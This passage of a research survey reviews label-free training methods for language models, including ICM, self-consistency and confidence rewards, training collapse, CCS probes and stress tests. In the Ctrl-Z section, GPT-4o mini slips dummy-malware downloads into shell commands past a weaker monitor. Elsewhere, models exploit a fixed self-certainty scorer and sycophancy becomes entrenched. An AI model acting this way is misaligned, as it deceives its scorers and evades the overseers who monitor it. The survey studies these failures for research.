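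| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63 | 69 | ICM, slightly |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74 | 79 | Human |

ICM with 5,000 pairs also beat 512 human labels, by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. Wen and colleagues consider this the relevant comparison for tasks where human labels are too expensive to collect in bulk, but it gives ICM about ten times as many examples. The 6% lead implies that 512 human labels gave Sonnet an accuracy of 73% to 75%, depending on whether the 6% is in percentage points or relative. ICM with 512 pairs reached 74%, so its lead there seems to come almost entirely from the extra data. With Haiku, ICM led even with the same number of examples.

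With Sonnet, the advantage of human labels was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these parts, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Those labels must have contained information that ICM did not extract from the base model.

Production labels are a harder standard than the single crowdworker votes that ICM beat on Alpaca. A stronger base model evidently made better use of the production labels.

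### How good was the assistant?

The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained with ICM labels was better at chat and safety, and it improved about 2.5 times faster on chat. It was worse at mathematics and code. The weakness in mathematics fits the RewardBench results, where good human labels helped most on hard questions. The average depends on how much weight each category gets, so the two assistants would not be equally good for someone who mainly wanted help with programming.

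Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, did the grading. Using a separate grader is a sensible precaution, because an assistant can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model that trained it, and a different model may not share them. But some problems could escape this grader:

- **Shared tastes.** Models from the same company, trained on similar text, may both favour long or confident answers. An assistant that learned to write that way would score well with both.
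- **Errors that people miss.** If the grader learned from human judgments, it probably inherited their blind spots.
- **Improvements that people miss.** An assistant whose judgment was better than the grader's might get no credit for it, so the comparison could also be unfair to ICM.

Improvements that the grader misses matter most here, because a grader that reflects human judgment can't show whether the method works on tasks people can't judge. For mathematics and code, checking final answers and running tests would give more direct evidence.

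### Why did the first version report a win?

In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues reported that the assistant trained without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart. The experiment was different in almost every respect:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Model that produced the labels | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Response pairs | About 400,000 | 5,000 |
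| Episodes of reinforcement learning | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model | A Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| Result for the ICM assistant | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

The assistant in the first version was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku but the reward model on the older Claude 3 Haiku, which Wen and colleagues called an oversight. ICM itself labelled only 6,000 of the 400,000 pairs. A preliminary reward model was trained on those pairs and then labelled the rest, about 98% of the total. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for the one trained on human labels.

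Both assistants were also much weaker than the publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant.

The two results are compatible, but too much changed between them to tell which change removed the lead. The cause may be the stronger model, since human labels overtook ICM on RewardBench only with Sonnet. It could also be the longer training. If ICM labels mainly make an assistant improve faster at chat, a run of 20,000 episodes might stop while that assistant is still ahead. The revised result deserves more weight because it comes from a stronger model and a much longer run.

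### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some related methods skip the labelled dataset and reward a model directly for agreeing with itself or for being confident. They mostly train models to solve problems with a definite final answer.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, have a model answer each problem *k* times and count how many responses reach each final answer. A response with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. The pair then counts in training with weight

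*w* = (*V*<sub>most</sub> − *V*<sub>least</sub>) / *k*

where the *V*s are the numbers of votes. Suppose a model solves Beth's cookie problem eight times and gets 6 five times, 3 twice and 12 once. A solution ending in 6 is preferred to the one ending in 12, with a weight of (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. If the votes were reversed, so that 12 got five and 6 got one, training would favour the wrong answer with the same weight.

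After two rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model improved from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% when trained on known correct answers. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it improved from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% when trained on known correct answers. The method works because answers with a larger share of the votes are usually more likely to be right. Vote share and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.8.

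Prasad and colleagues left out problems on which the model's answers varied too much. On MATH, they got the best results by dropping every problem whose most common answer got less than half the votes. A looser limit let in more wrong labels, and a stricter one left fewer than 700 training pairs. They chose this limit, and when to stop training, by checking accuracy on problems with known answers, so the procedure still depended on some golden labels.

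A simpler version gives a response a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then typically subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight responses match, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each matching response gets +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29.

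### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards need no final answer to count, so in principle they could apply to any kind of response. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. At each position in a response, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from giving every token in the vocabulary an equal chance:

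self-certainty = average over positions of KL(*U* ‖ *p*)

Here *p* is the model's distribution over the next token and *U* is the uniform distribution. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, instead reward low entropy, which means little uncertainty about the next token:

reward = − average over positions of H(*p*)

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the rewards at one position would be as follows, using natural logarithms.

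| Probabilities of the two tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | −0.06 |

Both rewards rise with the model's confidence, whether or not the more probable token is right. Negative entropy can't go above zero, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 MATH problems with three kinds of reward. The training included nothing like LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

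| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Match with the golden answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

The improvement in programming was large, but it depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 8.1%.

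Much of what these rewards teach may be how to respond to the prompt. A smaller Qwen model scored only 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1%. The model can hardly have learned school arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must have been able to do most of it already.

Agarwal and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with seven billion parameters did at least as well with the entropy reward as with standard methods trained on 60,000 labelled examples. The gains were smaller on Llama 3.1, and there were none on a test of individual human values. The last result matters for assistants because a model can be confident about what people value and still be wrong about a particular person.

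Qwen models may have seen some of the test problems before. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* therefore tests a seven-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text without the test material. The model's reasoning still improved substantially after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example, so leaked answers don't fully explain the gains.

### Why accuracy rises first

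He and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, rewarding the majority answer makes a model give its initial majority answer every time. If each update doubled the odds of that answer, its probability would go from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

Training a model on its own most common answers can raise its accuracy even though it learns nothing new. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven of ten problems, and 20% of the time on the other three, where a wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. After training, it always gives the answer that was most common before, so its accuracy rises to 70%, but it is also completely confident in its wrong answers to the other three problems.

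The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) names two conditions for entropy rewards to be informative. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the task. Training can weaken this correlation by making the model more confident in all its answers.

Improvement on one problem can also carry over to others. Before training, the Llama model used by Prasad and colleagues scored 51.8% on GSM8K by majority vote over eight attempts. After training, it scored 63.9% with a single attempt at problems it had not trained on. If it had only learned to give its old majority answers, it would not have scored above 51.8%.

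### When training collapses

If each problem only moved towards its own majority answer, accuracy in the ten-problem example would stop at 70%. In practice it often falls much further. The longest runs by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also found that stability depended heavily on the number of training problems. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more its answers got worse while the majority reward kept rising.

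Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share. In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, and the model's log odds between them on problem *i* are

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *u*<sub>*i*</sub> + *λv*

The number *u*<sub>*i*</sub> affects only problem *i*, while *v* affects all of them, like a general habit of preferring a certain answer. The strength of this shared influence is *λ*. With *N* problems, each *u*<sub>*i*</sub> gets only 1/*N* of the training signal, but *v* gets a contribution from every problem. These contributions cancel out as long as the model favours different answers equally often across the problems. If one answer becomes slightly more common by chance, the model starts to favour it on more problems, which strengthens the training signal on *v*. Eventually the model gives every problem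 the same answer and earns a perfect majority reward.

Training on individual problems works against this, because a problem with a firm answer is hard to tip. With three responses per problem, a shared lean grows only while the preferred answers have a probability below about 79%. More problems mean slower progress on each one, which gives the lean more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

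*λ*² *N* ln(0.096 / *F*) exceeded about 2.6, where *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

and *p* is the initial probability of the preferred answer. Take *λ* = 0.1 as an arbitrary example. If *p* is 60%, *F* is 0.048 and the limit is about 370 problems. If *p* is 70%, *F* is 0.084 and the limit is about 1,900.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula is less useful for predicting collapse. Predictions from the network's initial state underestimated the danger and were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Adding a bonus for varied answers didn't preserve accuracy, because the instability moved to another shared pattern.

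The Alpaca search without consistency rules, which gave every example the same label, looks like a similar failure, as does the collapse during iterative fine-tuning on 30,000 examples. Ding's theory doesn't cover either case, but in both, a model's own answers also shaped its later ones.

Training can be stable and still leave a model confidently wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. The model came to give those wrong answers more consistently, but its scores on two mathematics competitions still improved.

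Confidence rewards also fail in different ways. In He and colleagues' comparison, the majority and self-certainty rewards deteriorated most slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, since every additional token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs with an entropy reward, the model ended up repeating a single character regardless of the prompt.

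The starting model also matters. In He and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3.1 base model failed by step 40, while a version further trained on example responses lasted longer. Across seven models, those that collapsed later benefited more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse to choose a model, which takes little compute. They say that measuring it requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those based on correct answers, so the measurement does require correct answers.

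### Should the scorer stay fixed?

An ICM reward model stays the same while the assistant trains, so the assistant can't raise its score merely by becoming more confident. But a model can still learn to exploit a fixed scorer. When Zhao and colleagues used the original model's self-certainty as a fixed reward, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Letting the scorer change along with the model prevented this in their experiment, but He and colleagues' longer runs show that changing scorers can fail too.

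He and colleagues see more promise in checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as running a program or having software verify a proof. In one experiment, a model judged its own solutions to puzzles where the goal is to find a sum that reaches a target number. This worked much better than an entropy reward, probably because checking such a sum is far easier than finding it. Few requests to an assistant can be checked this way. A program can't determine whether advice to a grieving person was kind, for example, so assistants will probably still need a reward model for much of their training.

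### What people still supply

For an assistant, people could write a more detailed task description than one sentence. Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles. For each principle, ICM would label which of two responses follows it better, and a reward model trained on those labels would then guide the assistant's training. People would write a few principles instead of judging thousands of responses, but a badly worded principle would affect every label made with it. In their blog post, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

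People also choose the prompts and the responses to compare. If none of the 5,000 pairs involved a user asking for help with a crime, the labels would contain no direct guidance on when to refuse. The wording around a task can also matter. Zhao and colleagues' original set-up failed on larger models, which solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. To fix this, the researchers simplified the instructions, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem.

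A high RewardBench score isn't enough to show that the model applies the description as intended, because two interpretations of "harmless" may differ only on rare requests. It would be more useful to check which response the reward model scores higher when the principles conflict, as with a question about drug doses that could come from a nurse or from someone at risk. Wen and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help people with this check, since the responses may be too difficult for people to judge alone.

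## What goes wrong on unbalanced, unanswerable or misleading data?

Most tests of these methods have used convenient data, in which about half the claims are true, every claim has a definite answer, and no feature is easier for the model to pick up than truth. Anyone who needs labels for a task that people can't check has no way of knowing whether their data meets these conditions. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that break each condition and found that no method worked reliably on any of them.

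### The methods compared

The tests used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which judged each claim without first writing reasoning. Every method could use unlabelled examples of the task. Some could also use correct labels for a much easier task, judging claims that one number is larger than another. This approach is called easy-to-hard generalization, and the hope is that what a probe learns from easy cases carries over to hard ones.

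| Method | Source of the truth score | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Probability of True against False | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapping | The same, after examples with the model's own earlier predictions | None |
| Random probe | A random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS | A direction that gives opposite answers opposite, confident scores | None |
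| First principal component | The direction along which contrast pairs differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A direction that separates true from false number comparisons | Easy task |
| CCS with easy labels | A direction that does well on both of the previous criteria | Easy task |
| Ensembles | A weighted sum of 128 or 256 probes | None, or easy task |

To see what was achievable, Canavan and colleagues also tested prompts and probes that used correct labels for the task itself.

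The evaluation used accuracy on some datasets and AUROC on others. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the examples, so a method can have a high AUROC even if nobody knows what threshold separates True from False.

### Misleading features

In the simplest test, the 8-billion-parameter model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and drew attention to it. In one version, the prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and periods. In a third, it was written in the past or future tense instead of the present.

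| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| A different tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. It is also the only one that looks like evidence. Relying on a professor's answer is reasonable for a model that can't do the arithmetic, and it is a mistake here only because the professor in this dataset is right half the time. The weakness still matters in practice because many real claims come with someone's opinion, which may be wrong. The 2023 experiments with Alice showed a similar problem in CCS and other unsupervised probes, and these results extend it to prompting.

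The political statements from the fact-checking site are a more natural test, because the distraction was already in the data. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy. The same was true when the prompt asked about accuracy, except for the ensembles of principal components.

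Asking for each feature in turn is a useful control because it shows that the methods could sort these statements well, but by the wrong feature. Part of the reason may be that a small model doesn't know whether a particular claim about taxes or crime is accurate, while the wording often reveals the speaker's politics.

On a dataset of comments from a news site, the model had to recognize sexually explicit comments, and the competing feature was toxicity. The model's ignorance is a less likely explanation for these results, because sexual content is usually easy to recognize. Yet only bootstrapping produced labels that clearly matched sexual content better than they matched toxicity. Bootstrapping had failed on the political statements, and the ensembles that had coped with those statements failed here. Without correct labels, a user could not have told which method to trust on which dataset.

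### Unbalanced data

CCS should have particular trouble with unbalanced data because of how it normalizes activations. Suppose truth adds 1 to a text's score, falsehood subtracts 1, and every solution in the training set is wrong. Then all texts ending in "Yes" are false and all texts ending in "No" are true. When CCS subtracts each group's average, it removes the effect of truth along with that of the final word, and every text ends up with a score of zero.

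If the training set contains a few correct solutions, the information survives in a weaker form. Let *q* be the share of correct solutions. After normalization, the difference between the two texts in a pair is 4(1 − *q*) for a correct solution and −4*q* for a wrong one. The variance of these differences is

16*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 4 for a balanced set but only about 0.16 when *q* is 1% or 99%. Truth then accounts for about 25 times less variance than before, and the first principal component is more likely to follow something else.

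Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, using the smaller model. CCS and the principal-component method did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, as the calculation predicts. But with only wrong solutions, they did at least as well as with a balanced set.

This is surprising, because the calculation treats the two cases alike. They may differ in practice because the calculation uses the answer key, while the activations reflect the model's own judgment. If the model judges some wrong solutions to be right, its judgments still vary within a set of wrong solutions, and normalization doesn't remove that variation. Its judgments of correct solutions may be more uniform. Comparing how much the model's scores vary within each group would test this.

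The other unbalanced dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a real use of these methods. Each example is a sequence of ten shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote most of them while doing a system administrator's task. In the malicious sequences, it also tried to download and run dummy malware. The dataset had 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and the test tasks did not appear in the training set. The methods were trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and then had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

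| Method | Model | Safe share of training set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe | 70 billion | Not used | 0.87 |
| Easy-to-hard probe | 8 billion | Not used | 0.67 |
| CCS | 8 billion | 50% | 0.75 |
| All other methods | Either | 99% or 100% | 0.75 at most |

The easy-to-hard probe learns only from number comparisons, so the mix of safe and malicious training sequences can't affect it. The direction it learns from these simple statements ranks shell commands surprisingly well, but only in the larger model. In the smaller one, it did worse than CCS on a balanced set.

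Even with an AUROC of 0.87, a person looking for rare attacks would have to check many safe sequences. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and that the scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80 of the attacks would also flag about 2,240 safe sequences, so fewer than 4% of the flagged sequences would be malicious.

The unsupervised methods did poorly on this dataset even when half the training sequences were malicious, so imbalance is not the only difficulty. In a blog post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues blame salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would do little better than guessing.

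The way the researchers selected the sequences may also have made some harder to classify and others easier. In the original experiment, a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, monitored the commands, and an audit could end an attack that looked too suspicious. The dataset keeps only successful attacks, which are probably the ones Llama was worst at recognizing. But 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command written by Llama, and none of the malicious ones do, so a method could classify some sequences correctly by recognizing which model wrote the commands.

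### Questions without an answer

Some claims have no correct label, and others are beyond what the model can judge. A useful method would give both kinds a score in the middle. To test whether theirs does, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value claims, such as an argument that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic personal liberty. GPT-4o mini had rewritten the political claims as answers to questions, so that they resembled the math problems, and removed anything that could be objectively right or wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model scored both the solutions and the political claims.

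High accuracy on the math problems was not enough to pass this test, so the researchers added a measure of relative confidence. Let *G* be the scores of the math solutions, *P* the scores of the political claims, and *μ*<sub>*G*</sub> and *μ*<sub>*P*</sub> their averages. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / [½ Var(*G*) + ½ Var(*P*) + ¼ (*μ*<sub>*G*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*P*</sub>)²]

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both kinds of claim count equally, so the measure is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the math solutions. Three invented cases illustrate the measure.

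| Scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| Math solutions at 1 or −1, political claims all at 0 | 100% |
| Math solutions and political claims both at 1 or −1 | 50% |
| Math solutions near 1, political claims near −1, each with a variance of 0.1 | 5% |

In the last case, the method has learned to tell math from politics and little else. Relative confidence doesn't measure whether the math scores are right. A method that gave the solutions random scores of 1 and −1 could also reach 100%, so the researchers also reported AUROC on the math solutions.

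Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the math solutions, but every method that lacked correct labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means the math scores are only about 22% more spread out than the political ones. A probe trained with correct labels for the math solutions and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did well on both measures, so the activations contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of claim.

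The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated math from politics. Bootstrapping labeled the math well but ended up marking all politically liberal answers correct. One of the ensembles ranked the math solutions less accurately.

None of these methods encourages leaving a claim undecided. The CCS loss penalizes a probability of 0.5, whether or not the question has an answer. Bootstrapping puts only True and False labels in its prompts, and once a few liberal answers are labelled True, the model can easily continue the pattern. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on statements that are plainly true or false. The prompt also encourages the model to label opinions, because it ends with "I think this claim is" and people often call an opinion true when they merely agree with it.

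ICM also has only the two labels. Mutual predictability gives a confidence score for each label, which Mahbub and colleagues used to decide which survey questions to put to people. But if the model can easily continue a pattern of marking liberal answers True, those labels will get high confidence scores too.

### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a less salient feature might be the right one even if the most salient feature is wrong. So they combined many probes, either random directions or the leading principal components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

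**Weighting by consensus** adds probes to the ensemble one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the training examples. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its answers so that the probes don't cancel out. This needs no labels, but if most of the probes respond partly to political leaning, the consensus probably will too.

**Weighting by easy labels** gives more influence to probes that do well on the number comparisons. Each weight is proportional to

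e<sup>(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1</sup>

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The idea is that unlabelled data supplies the candidate features and the easy labels exclude the irrelevant ones. A simpler version of the same idea trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones.

The remedies helped in some cases, most clearly on the political statements, where ensembles of principal components followed accuracy more closely than political leaning. But they did not prevent the confusion between toxicity and sexual content, and no combination brought relative confidence on the mixed dataset up to 60%. Labels from an easy task can exclude a distraction only if following it gives wrong answers on that task. Number comparisons have no political leaning or toxicity, so they don't directly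 test whether a probe responds to either.

The researchers also tried cluster normalization on the problems with a professor's answer, but it made no appreciable difference. On another model, it had recovered much of the accuracy that CCS lost because of Alice's opinion. Alice's opinion was always positive or negative, while the professor gave a different number for each problem, so the prompts with the professor's answers may not have formed such clear clusters. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to have equal variance made the results worse.

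Canavan and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, labeling an unbalanced training set with a rough classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and then resampling it until the two labels are equally common. They note that the other problems could interfere. For example, if the rough labels followed political leaning, resampling would balance the two parties rather than the true and false statements.

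### A later method that combines CCS with other labels

AI agents working for Wen and colleagues later found a more elaborate way to use CCS alongside imperfect labels. The method trains a probe on every layer, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and chooses whichever sign of the probe agrees more often with a weaker model's labels. It then fine-tunes the strong model, giving more weight to examples where the probe and the weaker model agree. Finally, it rewards the model for confident answers that reverse when the two responses being compared swap places. On chat preferences, the method recovered 93% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

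This is far better than the earlier methods did on the same task, and neither the layer nor the sign depends on correct labels. But the agents could check their test scores while developing it, and Wen and colleagues did not try it on misleading, unbalanced or unanswerable data. The weaker model's labels would help with a misleading feature only if that model were not misled in the same way. If both models sorted statements by political leaning, the examples they agreed on would be the ones that followed leaning most clearly.

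### How much do the stress tests show about ICM?

Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, but used bootstrapping as a substitute that needs less compute. Both methods depend on the model's own predictions, so ICM would probably also be vulnerable to salient features. Its consistency rules might help on math problems, but they would help little on the shell commands, because one sequence being safe implies nothing about another. Without such rules, ICM might give every sequence the same label, as it did with the Alpaca examples. If it labeled every sequence safe in a set that is 99% safe, it would be 99% accurate but find no attacks.

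Some of the scores may be lower because none of the methods used fine-tuning. But fine-tuning seems unlikely to fix labels that follow the wrong feature, since a model trained on them would learn that feature.

Choosing each unsupervised probe's sign with correct labels made the probes look better than they would in practice, because no AUROC could fall below 0.5. A user who chose the wrong sign for a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would get 0.25, and malicious sequences would tend to rank as the safest. The choice of layer could have made the probes look worse on some datasets, since the best layer for GSM8K may have been a poor one for politics or shell commands.

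Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of math and political claims is the least realistic dataset. The two kinds of text differ so much that some methods just sorted them by source. Math problems ranging from easy to unsolved would be harder to sort this way, and would directly test whether a method's confidence falls when the model can't find the answer.

### Why such failures could go unnoticed

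A method can fail even when every sign of quality that can be checked without an answer key looks good. For example, labels that follow political leaning can be consistent, confident and easy to predict from one another. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that the labels are correct, because nearly all the methods made the same mistake on the political statements.

Checking a small sample by hand works poorly when the important cases are rare. If 1% of sequences are malicious, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Finding about 30 attacks to test a detector on would mean checking roughly 3,000 sequences. Hand-checking is impossible for tasks that people can't judge, and a sample limited to cases they can judge may leave out the very cases where a misleading feature doesn't match the truth.

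The experiment with political statements suggests a check that needs no ground-truth labels. A user could ask the model to label the statements separately for accuracy and for political leaning. If the two sets of labels are nearly the same, one of them is probably wrong. The check works only for distractions that someone has thought of.

Training a model on its own outputs can also strengthen a fault it already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) fine-tuned models to have a known fault and then applied several kinds of training that reward consistency. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem. Of the runs on models with a misleading association between certain words and a restaurant's rating, half reduced the fault. Two other faults became less common in most runs: exploiting flaws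 in how a task is scored, and giving harmful advice on topics outside the fine-tuning data.

In a control experiment, models trained on a single output per prompt, with no selection for consistency, did not become more sycophantic on average. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit, which selection for consistency reinforces, whereas exploiting a scoring flaw takes a different form each time. Sycophancy increased greatly in Llama base models but hardly at all in versions already trained to follow instructions. The study did not include ICM or CCS, but its advice to retest a model after such training would apply to them too.

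Doing well on the new datasets would not establish that a method is safe, since real tasks may have other difficulties. For instance, Canavan and colleagues did not consider models that deliberately interfere with the labelling. In the comments on Shrivastava and colleagues' post, a reader worried that developers would make the smallest change that passed the latest benchmark. One of the researchers replied that a method would be worth using for some purposes if it solved 90% of the problem on realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people.

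## Can the method label moral judgments and the opinions of groups?

Whether a joke is offensive can depend on who is asked, unlike whether a solution to a math problem is correct. To measure the accuracy of ICM's labels on moral judgments and opinions, researchers therefore have to decide whose answer counts as the golden label, and that choice can change the result.

### What counts as correct when people disagree?

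Suppose five people judge whether an online comment is offensive. Three say no, and the other two, who belong to the group the comment is about, say yes. The label "not offensive" is correct if the standard is the majority's view, wrong if it is that group's view, and 60% accurate if it is compared with each person's own judgment.

Real annotators disagree in similar ways. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), members of a group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often disagree with the majority of annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority on eight tasks. When judging the sentiment of a text, about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority. Some may have been careless or misunderstood the task, but using the majority label means counting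 every minority view as a mistake.

A model can score high against the majority and still agree less often with individuals. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 500 moral judgments. Any two of them agreed 88.1% of the time on average, which implies that all three agreed on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the rest. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority on 88.9% of the items. If all its mismatches were on items where the annotators had split, it would agree with a randomly chosen annotator about 90% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agree with one another. If they were all on unanimous items, it would agree about 83% of the time, less often than the annotators do.

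### Moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM against crowdworkers' judgments. They used four base models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), and OLMo 2 (13 billion).

One set of 2,024 claims came from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. A typical claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. With zero-shot prompting, the smaller Llama base model was only slightly better than chance, and the larger one was about 75% accurate. ICM was also more accurate than the chat versions of all four models, which improved only slightly when given many human-labelled examples.

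The other set came from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 examples from each of four parts:

- **Commonsense morality** asks whether the narrator of a short story did something clearly wrong, such as feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat.
- **Deontology**, the branch of ethics concerned with duties, asks whether an excuse is reasonable. One person tries to get out of preparing for a meeting by saying they are not in the mood.
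- **Justice** asks whether a claim about what someone deserves is reasonable.
- **Utilitarianism** asks which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

ICM improved on zero-shot prompting in all four parts, but by very different amounts.

| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Zero-shot (%) | ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
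| Deontology and justice | Llama 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 70B | under 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 70B | 76 | 82 |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |

Fine-tuning on human labels gave better results than ICM's labels taken directly. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most parts.

These results don't show that ICM's search was necessary, because Alizadeh and colleagues did not test bootstrapping or prompts with randomly labelled examples, which had accounted for much of the improvement on other tasks. Norm Bank also includes material from the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the two datasets are not fully independent. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of its examples with their labels.

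Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But this part of ETHICS asks only about one person's pleasure, so it hardly tests that ability. Their prompt may have contributed to the low scores, because it first asked which statement was "more useful" and then asked the model to judge a claim about which was more pleasant. In one example, the narrator plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The nap may well be more useful, even if the giggling is more pleasant.

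The labels for this part are also less certain because Hendrycks and colleagues required less agreement among annotators. Machidon and colleagues used different items and found that leading chat models matched the majority on 88% to 92% of the utilitarian comparisons and 82% to 88% of the justice items.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

Hendrycks and colleagues designed ETHICS to avoid moral dilemmas. They told writers to leave out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and discarded examples on which annotators disagreed. For commonsense morality, deontology and justice, at least four of five annotators had to give the same label. For longer stories from an internet forum, at least 95% of the votes had to agree.

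High accuracy on ETHICS therefore shows that ICM can recover judgments that most of these annotators shared, but not that it can handle disputes. The filter also lets through some disputed acts. If 60% of people would call an act wrong, a panel of five still has a 42% chance of reaching the required agreement. In about a fifth of those cases, the panel would agree on the label that most people reject.

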